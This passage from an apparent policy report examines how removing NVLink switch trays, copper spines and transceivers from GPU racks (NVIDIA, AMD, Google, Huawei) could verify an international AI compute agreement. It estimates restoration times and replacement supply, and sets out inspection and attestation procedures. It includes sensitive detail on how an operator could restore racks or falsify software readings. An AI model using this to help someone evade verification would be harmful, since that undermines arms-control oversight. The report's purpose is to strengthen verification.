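An inspector can't assume that every Vera Rubin rack has the same number of scale-out sockets. Chu and colleagues describe versions with four or eight per compute tray, or 72 or 144 per rack. They also expect most large cloud companies to replace the BlueField-4 module with their own network hardware. Some operators will run copper cables with built-in electronics from the scale-out sockets to nearby switches, so a rule that covered only optical transceivers would miss those cables.

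Removing only the switch trays would slow training less on a Rubin rack than on a GB200 rack, because Rubin's scale-out network is four times as fast, at 200 GB/s per GPU. In the earlier example of eight GPUs sharing each layer of Llama 3.1 405B, a GB200's network card took almost twice as long to send the results as the GPU took to calculate them. A Rubin GPU performs 16-bit arithmetic about 1.6 times as fast, so it would take 1.5 microseconds to calculate the results and 1.15 to send them. The network would still slow training, but sending would no longer take up most of the time.

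Isolated groups of Rubin GPUs can also do more training than Blackwell groups of the same size. Chu and colleagues put Rubin's 8-bit speed at about 3.5 times that of the GB200. The table gives the time to reach 10²⁴ operations, assuming that every group sustains 40 percent of its rated speed and that Blackwell runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Isolated group | Blackwell, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
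|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPUs | 8 years | 5 years | 14 months |
| 8 GPUs | 4 years | 2.5 years | 7 months |
| 72 GPUs | 160 days | 100 days | 23 days |

Real training runs would probably fall short of the 8-bit figures, since faster chips are harder to use fully. But if an agreement allowed groups of four GPUs because they needed years to reach the limit, negotiators would have to reconsider that allowance for Rubin. They should define the permitted group by its total computing speed, so that the number of GPUs allowed falls as the chips improve.

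### Kyber

Kyber, NVIDIA's planned rack for 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, replaces the cable spine with a rigid circuit board called a midplane. The compute trays stand upright at the front, and the switch trays sit behind them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), the board carries every NVLink connection between GPUs in the rack. Trade analyses describe it as close to a square metre in area and 78 layers thick. The same connections would otherwise need more than 20,000 cables.

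Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, counted 72 connector housings on the side of the midplane that faces the compute trays. Each appears to have 152 pins, for a total of almost 11,000 pins. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) describes three layers in the version NVIDIA showed: a board with processors and GPUs, the midplane, and a backplane.

If the switch trays come out separately, as they do on the NVL72, removing them would be enough to cut NVLink. Removing the midplane too could make the restriction much harder to reverse. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* attributes the delay to the difficulty of making the midplane without defects, so an operator who had given up the midplane would struggle to have a copy made. But a midplane with thousands of pins might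 be easy to damage during removal, and nobody outside NVIDIA can judge how practical the work would be until the company publishes service instructions.

NVIDIA responded to the report by saying "Our roadmap is intact" but gave no date. Negotiators drafting an agreement in late 2026 would have no installed Kyber racks to deal with, though they could ask for a removable midplane while the design is still changing.

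### AMD, Google and Huawei

AMD's Helios rack is the closest to the NVL72. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes 72 GPUs, each with 18 connections spread over separate switch trays. AMD designed the rack to keep all its GPUs connected when one path fails, so removing only some of the switch trays would probably just slow the network, and disabling it would require removing all of them.

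Helios also has an unusually fast scale-out network, at up to 2.4 terabits (300 gigabytes) per second per GPU. Its scale-up network carries about 1.8 TB/s per GPU in each direction, which is only six times as much, compared with 18 times in a GB200 rack and 9 times in a GB300 or Vera Rubin rack. Removing the switch trays but leaving the optics would therefore achieve less on Helios than on any of NVIDIA's racks.

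In several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs, Google has grouped 64 chips in a cube, four along each edge, and linked each chip directly to its neighbours with copper. The cube contains no switch to remove. Fibres lead from its six faces to optical circuit switches, which use mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another. Each face has 16 chips, so a cube has 96 of these outside links.

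Removing the optical circuit switches would be a weak restriction. They only pass light along, so an operator could join the fibres by hand and get a fixed version of the same network. Removing the transceivers at the cubes would be better, because it would leave isolated groups of 64 chips. Dividing a cube further would mean removing copper cables between its trays. Newer TPUs may have other layouts, so negotiators would need Google's wiring plans for each generation.

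Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips across several racks, and its scale-up network runs over fibre. Pulling the transceivers, the quickest of the methods that work on an NVL72, would therefore cut the fast network as well as the slower one. Each server has eight Ascend chips and its own switch chips, so this would leave 48 groups of eight. The empty sockets would need blocking, as on an NVL72.

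### Co-packaged optics

With co-packaged optics, the converters that turn a network switch's electrical signals into light sit beside the switch chip in the same package. The fibre runs almost to the chip, so there is no transceiver to pull out. NVIDIA does this to save power and reduce the number of parts that can fail.

NVIDIA's versions still have some removable parts. The lasers are separate, and ServeTheHome's photographs of the Quantum-X800 Q3450 switch show them as plug-in modules along the top, with fibre connectors below. The converters have no light source, so the switch cannot send data without the lasers. Technicians could take out the lasers, unplug the fibres or remove the whole switch. A missing switch is the easiest of these for an inspector to see, but removing it affects every rack connected to it.

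So far, this technology has little effect on isolating a rack. NVIDIA uses it in the switches outside the rack, while the network cards in a Vera Rubin compute tray still have ordinary sockets. An inspector checking those sockets does not need to know which kind of switch is at the other end of the fibre. There would be fewer removed parts to count, though, because only one end of each link would have a transceiver.

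Chu and colleagues expect the SN6600, the version of NVIDIA's new Ethernet switch with ordinary transceivers, to be more common than the co-packaged version. NVIDIA named the cloud company CoreWeave among the first adopters of co-packaged switches, but CoreWeave describes using the SN6600 in its Vera Rubin clusters.

The links will be harder to remove once NVIDIA builds optics into the NVLink switches. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, report that the company has announced two such systems, the Rubin Ultra NVL576 and the Feynman NVL1152, each spanning several racks. Tom's Hardware describes the NVL576 as eight racks joined by co-packaged optics and expects it to be delayed or to ship in small numbers. According to The Decoder's account of the SemiAnalysis report, NVLink switches with built-in optics will not arrive before the Feynman generation, which follows Rubin.

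If NVLink ran between racks over fibre connected to the switch trays, removing every transceiver from the compute trays would still leave the racks joined by NVLink, their fastest network. An agreement would also have to cover those fibre connections, or require the operator to give up the switch trays.

### Suitability by design

| Design | What to remove | Links that remain | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
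| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | Switch trays, spine, transceivers | Processor links within each four-GPU tray | Good |
| HGX and DGX servers | Transceivers or network cards | NVLink among eight GPUs | Good for isolating servers, poor for removing NVLink |
| GB200 NVL4 | Transceivers, and the interposer if needed | Processor links, and possibly NVLink on each main board | Good for isolating trays, but the interposer is hard to inspect |
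| Vera Rubin NVL72 | All nine switch trays, and every module or cable in the network sockets | Processor links within each four-GPU tray | Good, but one returned switch tray may restore useful NVLink |
| Kyber | Probably the switch trays and midplane | Unknown | Unknown until NVIDIA publishes service instructions |
| AMD Helios | All switch trays, and the transceivers | Links inside each compute tray | Probably good, but only if both networks go |
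| Google TPU pods | Transceivers at each cube | Copper links among 64 chips | Good for isolating cubes, harder for smaller groups |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Transceivers | Links among eight chips in each server | Good if the sockets are blocked |
| Racks joined by co-packaged NVLink switches | Switch trays, or their fibres and lasers | With the trays gone, links inside each compute tray | Poor if the agreement covers only transceivers |

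## Who could supply replacements, and how fast

An operator who has handed over parts can try to buy, smuggle or copy replacements. The table lists the parts from hardest to easiest to replace.

| Part | Who designs and makes it | What a copy depends on | Published price | Suppliers in mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink switch tray | NVIDIA designs it, TSMC makes the chips, Foxconn reportedly builds the trays | A private protocol, NVIDIA's software and an advanced chip factory | None | No independent one known |
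| Copper cartridge | Amphenol and two other sources | Very precise connectors | Well under $216,000 for a rack's set | Possibly Luxshare |
| Scale-out network card | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's board layout, though other cards might serve | None | None known for the same card |
| Optical transceiver | Many companies | Shared standards | About $850 for a fast module | Several of the world's largest |

### Switch trays

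NVIDIA alone designs NVSwitch chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on an advanced production line. Foxconn is the sole manufacturer of NVLink switches for the GB200, according to a Taiwanese news report relayed in TweakTown's *NVIDIA is using Foxconn as the sole supplier of NVLink switches*. The report came out before the racks shipped, so NVIDIA may have added other manufacturers since.

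The chips are the bottleneck, since other electronics companies could probably build the trays if they had the chips. Chu and colleagues name Foxconn and Wistron as the main makers of circuit boards for NVIDIA's recent racks, so at least one other company has related experience.

To restore a rack, another company's chip would have to match NVLink at every level, not only in speed. Tom's Hardware's *Alchip responds to report that Nvidia is reportedly keeping prized NVLink tech* (2025) explains that a link like NVLink typically uses several protocols, which cover electrical signals, data transport and memory sharing between chips. The chip would also have to work with the software that starts and configures the links, which NVIDIA controls.

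Modifying NVIDIA's existing chips is no easier, since nacicankaya finds that nobody can do it without the vendor. Export controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so a Chinese company would probably have to use an older process, which would make its chip larger and hotter.

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking AI chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. The same reasoning applies to NVSwitch, which has one designer and one known chipmaker. The parties could ask for an account of every switch chip produced.

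### What NVLink Fusion gives other companies

In May 2025 NVIDIA announced NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets selected companies connect their own processors to NVIDIA's racks. CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* describes two arrangements. A customer can combine its own general-purpose processor with NVIDIA's GPUs, or its own AI chip with NVIDIA's processors. In the second arrangement, NVIDIA supplies a chiplet, a small piece of silicon, which the customer builds into the package of its AI chip to connect it to the NVLink switches.

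The switches also come from NVIDIA. A talk by NVIDIA (2025) lists the NVLink switch and the copper spine among the platform's parts, and the NVIDIA product page describes customers attaching their chips to that equipment. Neither source offers customers a licence to make switches.

Analysts disagree about what the programme covers. According to ABI Research, NVIDIA licenses only NVLink-C2C, the link between a processor and its GPUs, and not the faster NVLink 5. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* reports that processor makers can license the design of the NVLink ports and the memory protocol that runs over them. If the second report is right, some companies already have part of the knowledge they would need to build a compatible switch.

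Other suppliers would still lack the set-up software, which Tom's Hardware reports NVIDIA withholds even from companies with full access to the hardware designs. The article is based partly on a claim by an unnamed source at Alchip, a Taiwanese chip design company. Alchip's official reply praised NVLink Fusion but did not address the claim.

NVIDIA also requires every system in the programme to contain at least one NVIDIA product. A rack of NVIDIA GPUs already meets this requirement, so the rule would not by itself exclude a rival switch. But NVIDIA chooses who gets a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell*.

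Two NVIDIA partners could become suppliers of replacement switches. The American chip company Marvell (2026) announced that it would provide "NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking", but did not say whether this includes a switch. The same announcement lists "NVLink interconnect" among NVIDIA's contributions, which makes a Marvell switch less likely. Astera Labs, another American company, makes switches for other kinds of link. Its senior vice president, Omura (2026), mentions custom products for NVLink customers in *“AI Your Way” in Action* but names no compatible switch.

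No company is known to sell an alternative to NVSwitch, but negotiators should ask both companies what they have built, because either could have a head start of a year or more. NVIDIA names 16 partners in the programme, including Intel, Samsung and Amazon's cloud business. None is headquartered in mainland China.

### Copper cartridges

If the cartridges are passive, as NVIDIA's user guide describes them, they contain no chips or software to copy. The difficulty in making them is mechanical and electrical, because each of the 5,184 cables in a rack needs a precise connection at both ends, for a total of 10,368 connections.

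According to *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), each GPU has a connector with 72 pairs of wires, and each switch tray has four connectors with 144 pairs each. A rack's cartridges need 108 matching connectors. Most of the cost is in these connectors and in attaching the cables, because the connectors have to keep each signal from interfering with its neighbours. Patel and colleagues give no total price, but they dismiss an investors' estimate of $216,000 per rack as far too high.

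Amphenol, an American company, was NVIDIA's main supplier at first, but Patel and colleagues count three suppliers, whose shares vary over time. Connector Supplier's *Cable Backplanes Come of Age* lists products from Amphenol, Molex, TE and Samtec that can carry signals at the necessary speed. Not all of these products fit an NVL72, but they show that several companies have the skills to make a cartridge.

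Copying a connector this fast is still demanding. Connector Tips explains that a replacement has to match the original's materials, dimensions and electrical behaviour. Molex (2025) became a second source for a different family of fast connectors under a licence from Samtec, which gave it the specifications and test processes. Patents may be one reason for such licences, and a government that had decided to break an agreement would ignore those patents. The operator could also measure the matching connectors on its own compute trays.

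The Chinese company Luxshare may already be close to making a replacement cartridge. TrendForce's *Luxshare Reportedly Enters NVIDIA’s Chain, Eyeing at AI Chip Business* (2024) relays a report that Luxshare was developing connectors, power parts and cooling parts for the GB200. This does not establish that NVIDIA approved its connectors or that it made a full cartridge, but a planner should assume that a Chinese manufacturer could produce a working one.

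Ending production of the old cartridges might not end the supply, because new cartridges might fit old racks. Chu and colleagues report that the connectors at the back of a Vera Rubin compute tray are the same type as the GB300's and in the same positions. NVIDIA could confirm whether the new cartridges fit, or someone could test them.

Even experienced manufacturers have had trouble with the spine. Chu and colleagues report that its thousands of cables caused significant reliability problems in large installations. A first copy would probably have more faults, although an operator might accept a rack that worked most of the time.

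### Network cards and transceivers

The scale-out network cards are harder to replace than the transceivers that plug into them. In a GB200 tray, the network chips sit on a small board above the main compute board, and special cables connect them to the sockets at the front. Amphenol is the only supplier of these cables, according to Chu and colleagues, and workers easily damage them during assembly. An operator who had given up the network boards, cables and sockets would therefore need parts from both NVIDIA and Amphenol.

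Several companies sell ordinary network cards that fit PCIe slots, so an agreement that removes the original cards should also block any PCIe slots in the tray.

Optical transceivers are easy to replace because manufacturers build them to shared standards, so modules from different companies can work in the same socket. Chinese companies such as InnoLight and Eoptolink are among the largest makers, so a Chinese operator could buy replacements domestically. An American operator could choose from suppliers in several countries.

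Price would not be an obstacle. Patel and colleagues put the cost of a 1.6-terabit module, which is faster than those in a GB300 rack, at about $850 in 2024. At that price, modules would cost about $92,000 for one rack (108 modules) and about $128 million for a site with 1,390 racks (150,000 modules). NVIDIA's own-brand modules cost much more than generic ones, but an operator in a hurry could use those instead.

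No plausible agreement could control the supply of transceivers, because every large data centre uses them. So a restriction on optics has to rely on blocking sockets and inspecting frequently.

### Wiring the GPUs directly to one another

NVLink does not always need switches. NVIDIA's DGX-1 server of 2016 linked eight GPUs directly, each to four of the others.

Direct wiring would work poorly across a whole NVL72. A Blackwell GPU has 18 NVLink links, so it could connect directly to at most 18 of the other 71 GPUs. It would exchange only 50 GB/s in each direction with each of those 18, the same as through a GB200's network card. Data for the remaining GPUs would have to pass through at least one other GPU. Patel and colleagues note that AMD's and Intel's switchless designs of 2024 also had less bandwidth between any two chips than NVIDIA's switched network.

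Small groups would do much better. In a group of four, each GPU could use six links to each of the other three, giving every pair 300 GB/s in each direction. This would restore full NVLink bandwidth to the four GPUs in a compute tray and speed up serving a model that fits in one tray, but it would not let more GPUs work together.

The GB200 NVL4, which joins four GPUs through a small board inside its tray, suggests that Blackwell GPUs can work this way when NVIDIA designs the system for it. It is unknown whether the GPUs in an NVL72 would do so without NVIDIA's help, and an operator would need new hardware to join the wires.

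### Using another company's switches

Several companies are developing alternatives to NVLink. AMD, Cisco, HPE, Intel and others founded a consortium in May 2024 to create an open standard called UALink. According to ABI Research, they released the first specification a year later and expected products at the end of 2026. Other manufacturers are adapting Ethernet for use within a rack, and Huawei has its own network for its Ascend chips.

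None of these switches can replace NVSwitch in an NVL72. The circuits behind a GPU's NVLink ports follow NVIDIA's protocol, whatever cable or plug is used. An operator could in theory put a converter between the GPU and a UALink or Ethernet switch, but the converter would have to handle NVLink correctly, so designing it would present much the same problems as copying NVSwitch.

A Chinese operator would find it easier to buy complete Huawei machines than to connect NVIDIA's GPUs to Huawei's switches. Those machines would contain new chips, which an agreement could count like any others.

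PCIe is a partial exception, because Blackwell GPUs already support it. SiliconANGLE's *Astera Labs debuts new Scorpio smart fabric data center switch* (2026) describes the Scorpio X, a large new switch chip for AI machines. According to BTW Media, the chip has 320 PCIe 6.0 lanes that carry a total of 5.12 TB/s, counting both directions. BTW Media expected production in the second half of 2026. If each GPU used 16 lanes, one chip could connect 20 GPUs at 128 GB/s in each direction. That is about a seventh of NVLink's speed, but more than twice the speed of a GB200's network card.

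Using such a switch in an NVL72 would require new boards inside the compute trays. In a GB200, the GPUs reach the network cards through the Grace processor over PCIe 5.0, which is half as fast as PCIe 6.0. The GB300 connects its GPUs directly to the network cards, so it would be somewhat easier to adapt. Adapting either one would take serious engineering work and might not succeed.

### Using the scale-out network instead

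If an agreement requires removing the switch trays but not the optics, the operator can send training traffic through the network cards instead. In the earlier example with two GPUs per layer, this slowed a GB200 by about a quarter. With the 800-gigabit cards in a GB300, the same calculation gives a slowdown of about 14 percent.

Those faster cards are rated at twice the speed of the ones in a GB200, but upgrading would increase speed by less than that. If each card connects to the Grace processor through 16 lanes of PCIe 5.0, it can receive only about 63 GB/s, a quarter more than the existing cards provide.

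### Spares, dismantled racks and smuggling

Manufacturers, service companies and large operators need spares because switch trays and cartridges sometimes fail. Nobody publishes how many they hold. If spares amount to 1 or 2 percent of the installed trays, a site with 1,390 racks would have 125 to 250 spare trays, enough to restore 14 to 28 racks. An agreement based on a count of only the trays inside the racks would omit these spares.

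An operator could also restore a rack by dismantling another of the same model that is outside the agreement. Trays from the two-rack version of the GB200 are less useful because, as Patel and colleagues explain, half of each switch chip's capacity is used for cables at the front that lead to the neighbouring rack. The other half is enough for only 36 GPUs.

More used parts will become available as operators retire these racks. Most cloud companies write off such equipment over five or six years, according to Chu and colleagues, so the first GB200 racks could reach the second-hand market in large numbers around 2030. Switch trays from Vera Rubin racks might also serve as replacements, but they use a different signalling method, and it is unknown whether they would work with Blackwell GPUs.

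Resellers openly trade NVIDIA's scale-out switches. C2 Computer offers a used InfiniBand switch for HK$273,156 (about US$35,000), with "Many in stock" (*NVIDIA 920-9B210-00RN-0M2*). Fusion Worldwide lists 30 of a newer model with 144 ports (*920-9B36F-00RX-8S0*). Removing these switches, which sit outside the racks, would therefore cause only a short delay. NVLink switch trays do not seem to be on sale in the same way, perhaps because few companies have retired racks that contain them.

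Smugglers have brought restricted NVIDIA GPUs into China despite American export controls, and they could try the same with switch trays. The nine trays for one rack would fit in a van, but a site with 1,390 racks would need 12,510 trays, weighing between 225 and 690 tonnes based on the two weight classes in Lenovo's lifting caution. Someone would probably notice that many trays going missing from NVIDIA's customers or suppliers.

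A small shipment could still matter, because one restored rack can exceed the MIRI draft's training limit on its own in under half a year. Enforcing a limit that low requires detecting the loss of nine trays, but an agreement that bans only the largest training runs can tolerate some leakage.

### Restoration time

The estimates below are for a site with 1,390 GB300 racks, or about 100,000 GPUs. Apart from the labour times, which come from the earlier estimates, they rest on these assumptions:

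- Fifty teams of two work around the clock, and putting a part back takes as long as taking it out.
- Restarting the site and finding faults takes two to seven days.
- Transceivers arrive two to eight weeks after the order, and network cards one to six months after it.
- NVIDIA and its suppliers agree to help. They need one month to restart production of switch trays if they have the chips in stock, and six months if TSMC has to make them.
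- Production then matches the output of Vera Rubin switch trays. Tom's Hardware's estimate of 2,550 to 3,975 racks in a quarter implies 23,000 to 36,000 trays, so 12,510 trays would take about five to seven weeks.
- Suppliers can make new cartridges in the same period as the trays.
- Without NVIDIA's help, a compatible switch chip and its software take three to five years.
- A company without access to the original designs takes six to 18 months to copy the cartridges.

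| What the operator has to replace | Parts kept on site | Parts from existing suppliers | Parts designed anew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | 4 to 9 days | 3 to 9 weeks | Unnecessary |
| Network cards and transceivers | 4 to 6 weeks | 2 to 7 months | Probably unnecessary if PCIe cards fit |
| Switch trays | 1 to 2 weeks | 2 to 8 months | 3 to 5 years |
| Switch trays and spine | 3 to 5 weeks | 3 to 9 months | 3 to 5 years |

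A single rack would take much less time. With the parts on site, a team could put the switch trays back in a day, or the trays and spine in two or three days. If a service depot had spares and was willing to send them, delivery might take one to four weeks.

The estimate for designing a new switch is the least certain. UALink offers a rough comparison, with about two and a half years between the consortium's founding and its expected first products. Its members were experienced companies and could write the standard themselves. A company copying NVLink would have to work out someone else's standard, but it might save time by stealing the designs or hiring people who had worked on them. A licensed NVLink Fusion partner that already makes switches could also be faster.

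Removing the spine adds little to the longest estimate, because suppliers could copy the cartridges while engineers were still designing the switch. It helps most against an operator who obtains switch trays illegally, who would then also need cartridges. Those could take six to 18 months if no existing supplier would sell them.

**Large training runs.** The first row matters most to an operator who has lost both networks and wants to start a large training run. The run does not need NVLink, whose parts are the hardest to replace. Once the transceivers are back, the racks can train together through their network cards at perhaps three-quarters of full speed or better. How soon the run can start therefore depends mostly on the transceivers, which are the easiest parts to replace.

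After that, inspectors would have very little time. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs perform about 10²⁰ operations per second. At three-quarters of that rate, they would pass 10²⁴ operations in under four hours and match the computing used to train Llama 3.1 405B in about six days. Faults and poor coordination would slow real runs somewhat, but inspectors would still have to notice the restoration while it was under way.

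Removing the network cards as well would extend the minimum time to restore the racks from days to several weeks, even with the parts on site. This delay makes the case for removing them stronger than the extra labour alone would. However, the operator could avoid much of the delay if the PCIe slots stayed open.

The United States and China would take very different amounts of time to restore their racks. NVIDIA and Amphenol are American, so the US government could order them to supply parts if it left the agreement, though it would still depend on TSMC in Taiwan for new switch chips. China could not expect to buy switch trays from NVIDIA, so it would have to design its own if it could not smuggle enough.

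The same removal could be close to permanent for China, because newer GPUs might make a compatible switch pointless by the time a Chinese company finished it. Chu and colleagues assume a useful life of four years for these racks in their cost calculations.

China has the advantage in transceivers because it could order its own manufacturers to supply them. It would also control the spare parts for Huawei's machines. Negotiators should therefore compare how long each country would need to restore its own machines, rather than assume that removing the same parts from both is an equal sacrifice.

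### Whether easy reversal helps or hurts

A government that can recover its computing power gives up less under an agreement, so it may sign sooner. It can respond if another country cheats, and it can reverse the removal if the limits turn out to be badly chosen. Speed also matters because other ways of verifying an AI agreement are not ready. Scher and Thiergart expect most of them to need years of research, and removing parts could fill the gap in the meantime.

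But easy reversal also makes an agreement easy to leave, as Scher and Thiergart concede, and that can defeat its purpose. Short restoration times could make a crisis worse, because each government would know that the other could restore its machines within days, and would have a reason to start restoring its own first.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing joint reversal with reversal by one government. Governments that want to be able to relax the agreement need a way to return the parts by joint decision. The danger is that one government could reverse the removal quickly on its own. If the parts are in storage that neither side can open alone, the parties can still return them within weeks, while a government acting alone has to find replacements.

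Joint storage would delay a government that wants to restore its machines as soon as it suspects cheating. The government would accept this only if the other side faced a similar delay.

Restoring the racks should take long enough for the other parties to notice and respond. If inspectors visit every four weeks and governments need another four to agree on a response, restoration should take at least two months. By the estimates above, no removal would cause that long a delay while the parts stay on site. If the parts are no longer on site and existing suppliers are willing to help, removing the switch trays or the network cards would just reach two months, but removing only the transceivers might not. Continuous monitoring would reveal a violation sooner, so a shorter restoration time would be acceptable.

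For an agreement lasting a year or two, a restoration time of several months is a reasonable compromise, since it gives warning without asking governments to destroy anything. Under a longer agreement, the parties could destroy the removed switch trays, which would lengthen the delay most for countries that cannot buy new ones. Over decades, the GB200 and GB300 will become obsolete with or without their switches, and the agreement's effect will depend mainly on how it treats newer chips.

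## Recording the rack and accounting for the removed parts

An operator can restore a stripped rack to full connection within days if it obtains the parts. On a return visit, an inspector must therefore check whether the rack has changed and whether every removed part is still where it should be. The inspector needs two documents to do this. The baseline record describes the rack item by item after the removal, and both parties sign it. The parts register lists each tray, cartridge and module removed and where it went.

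### What to write down

| Item | Where it comes from | Could the operator falsify it? | Physical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack position and identity | Labels, floor plan, administration software | Easily | Fix the inspector's own tag to the frame |
| Tray serial numbers | Labels, and the management controller through Redfish | Yes, both | Photograph each label and compare it with the reading |
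| GPU serial numbers | Driver tools such as nvidia-smi, or signed attestation | The driver's output, yes. A signed answer is much harder | Difficult, because cold plates cover the chips |
| Network card serial numbers | Labels inside the tray, and the management controller | Yes | Open a few trays chosen at random |
| Photographs, front and rear | A camera that both sides have examined | Only by tampering with the camera or the files | Compare them with the rack before signing |
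| Empty slots | The inspector's own eyes | Only with a false panel | Shine a torch in, or reach in |
| Port map | The inspector's own eyes | Only with a hidden port or cable | Touch every socket and follow every cable |
| Firmware versions | Management controller, through Redfish | Yes, with modified firmware | None |
| Link state of each GPU | nvidia-smi | Yes, by changing the driver or its settings | Empty switch slots |

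Serial numbers matter because compute trays slide out almost as easily as switch trays, so an operator could move them between racks covered by the agreement and other racks. The operator might also try to fit newer trays, since the rear connectors of a Vera Rubin compute tray match those of a GB300 tray.

The administration software is poor evidence of what is in a rack. NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* explains how an administrator adds equipment to Base Command Manager, the program that runs NVIDIA's clusters. The administrator types in each tray's name, position and network port hardware addresses, but can leave the addresses out at first. The program then draws its rack diagram from these typed entries.

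The port map should identify each port by its position on the front of the tray, because software names can differ even when the hardware hasn't changed. NVIDIA's user guide for the GB200 calls the fourth scale-out port ibp11p3s0, while the instructions for adding racks call it ibP18p3s0, so an inspector who relied on names could wrongly accuse an operator of changing a card.

If two inspectors need ten minutes for each compute tray and an hour for the photographs and ports, one rack takes them about four hours. Technicians need about as long to remove the rack's switch trays, so both jobs can happen on the same day.

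### Why software readings need a physical check

Nearly every electronic reading in the record passes through equipment that the operator controls. NVIDIA's guide gives Redfish commands to read the firmware version of every component in a compute tray. The same chapter gives commands to clear the event logs, reset the controllers to factory settings and erase the storage that holds the system journal. These are ordinary maintenance tools, so an empty log proves nothing. An agreement could require the operator to hand over a copy of the log before clearing it.

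Compute trays also check the network for a new version of their operating system each time they start, and install any they find. An operator could supply one version on the day of the inspection and a different one the next day.

Another Redfish command reads how the manufacturer signed a controller's firmware, which helps confirm that the firmware is authentic. But the controller returns the answer as ordinary text, so if the operator had managed to modify the controller, he could make it return the expected answer.

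Signed hardware attestation is harder to fake. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and issues a certificate that matches it. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with a measurement of its own firmware, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. The inspector uses a new number each time, so the operator can't replay an old answer.

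Attestation still has weaknesses in this setting:

- A state might extract the key. Scher and Thiergart note that some AI chips, including the H100, contain such a key, but they consider existing chips probably insecure against the most capable states. They expect better-protected chips to take at least two years.
- The operator could pass the question on to a genuine GPU in another building. To prevent this, the inspector can unplug the tray's other cables and connect his own computer directly, although a hidden radio could still defeat him.
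- NVIDIA would normally issue the certificates. A Chinese inspector checking American racks would have to trust an American company.
- A signed answer shows that a chip is present, while the agreement depends on switches being absent. No chip can sign a statement that there is nothing in slot 19.

Attestation is therefore most useful for confirming that the GPUs are the same ones as before. An inspector's visual check is better evidence that the switches are absent than any reading. Negotiators should ask NVIDIA which signed reports a GB200 or GB300 GPU can produce after its switches are removed.

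Readings are still useful when they contradict what the inspector sees. If a controller reports a serial number that differs from the label, someone has changed a part or a label, and the inspector should open the tray. To cheat, an operator has to keep labels and readings consistent across 18 trays.

### Keeping models and customers out of the record

Operators will worry that an inspection reveals more than the condition of the rack. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security, because the openness that shows a country is complying may also make it less secure. They see the most promise in cooperative verification, in which the inspected party actively helps to show that it is complying.

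Counting trays and sockets reveals very little. The main risks are customer names on labels, data on drives and the details that software prints alongside the reading the inspector asked for. The operator's staff can handle the equipment while the inspector watches:

1. The operator finishes or moves all jobs and powers off the compute trays, which clears the memory of the GPUs and processors.
2. Technicians take out the removable drives, put them in a locked box in view of both sides, and cover any customer names.
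3. They start each tray from a USB stick with a small inspection program that both sides have examined beforehand, with the network cables unplugged.
4. The program prints only the agreed items, such as serial numbers, firmware versions and link state. The operator reads the printout before the inspector takes it.
5. The operator reviews the photographs in the same way, and both sides keep identical copies.

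The inspection program should request individual fields from nvidia-smi, because the standard display lists the programs running on each GPU. It should not run general diagnostic tools such as NVIDIA's NVDEBUG, which collects event logs, hardware inventories and health data into one archive, far more than an inspector needs.

Firmware versions are sensitive too, because an attacker could use them to work out which known security flaws the operator hasn't fixed. The full list could stay on site in a sealed envelope while the inspector takes away only a hash of the list and a random number, which is included so that nobody can work out the contents by testing guesses against the hash. At the next inspection, both sides open the envelope and check that the list matches the hash.

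A program on a USB stick still depends on the firmware of the tray it runs on, so a state with enough skill could use that firmware to falsify the program's readings. The procedure protects the operator well but makes the readings only somewhat more trustworthy.

### A completed record for one rack

The example rack is a GB200 NVL72 with its switch trays and transceivers removed and its copper spine still in place. The layout and the rack name A05 come from NVIDIA's instructions for adding racks, which number the rack's 48 units (slots) from the bottom. The serial numbers are invented. The entries assume that the rack still serves users, through copper ports with speed limiters.

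| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Rack A05, pod P1. Rack serial number R-0412, read before the removal. Inspector's tag 0057 on the left front post |
| Units 6–9 and 39–42 | Eight power shelves |
| Units 11–18 and 28–37 | 18 compute trays, serial numbers C-001 to C-018 |
| Units 19–27 | Empty. Transparent panels fitted, spine connectors visible behind them |
| Units 44–45 | Two management switches, optical sockets empty and blocked |
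| Units 1–5, 10, 38, 43 and 46–48 | No computing or network equipment |
| GPUs | 72, four in each compute tray, serial numbers G-001 to G-072 |
| Network cards | 72 scale-out cards and 36 BlueField-3 cards, serial numbers in an annex |
| Optical sockets on compute trays | 144, all empty and blocked |
| Copper ports on compute trays | 72, of which 36 have cables and speed limiters and 36 are blocked |
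| USB, console and display ports | All blocked after the inspection |
| Drives | 72 cache drives and 18 boot drives, bays locked |
| Firmware | Hash of the full list, with the list in envelope 0057 on site |
| Link state | No GPU shows "Completed" and "Success". Exact wording copied from the screen |
| Photographs | Whole rack from front and rear, and the front of each compute tray |
| Removed switch trays | Nine, serial numbers S-001 to S-009, now in crate 0057 |
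| Removed transceivers | 144, batch T-0057, handed to the buyer on the date of removal |

Each compute tray in the example keeps one copper port for users and one for its management controller. The limiters should hold the combined traffic of the two ports to 1 megabit per second.

NVIDIA's layout describes 11 of the 48 units as empty or holding other infrastructure. An inspector should look closely at these, because an operator could put an ordinary network switch there and run cables to it.

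### Where the removed parts should go

The parties can destroy the removed parts, store them under seal on site, send them to a third country or return them to the manufacturer. The best choice depends mostly on whether the operator could buy the same part again. The quantities below are for 1,000 GB300 racks.

| Part | Quantity | Agreement of one or two years | Longer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
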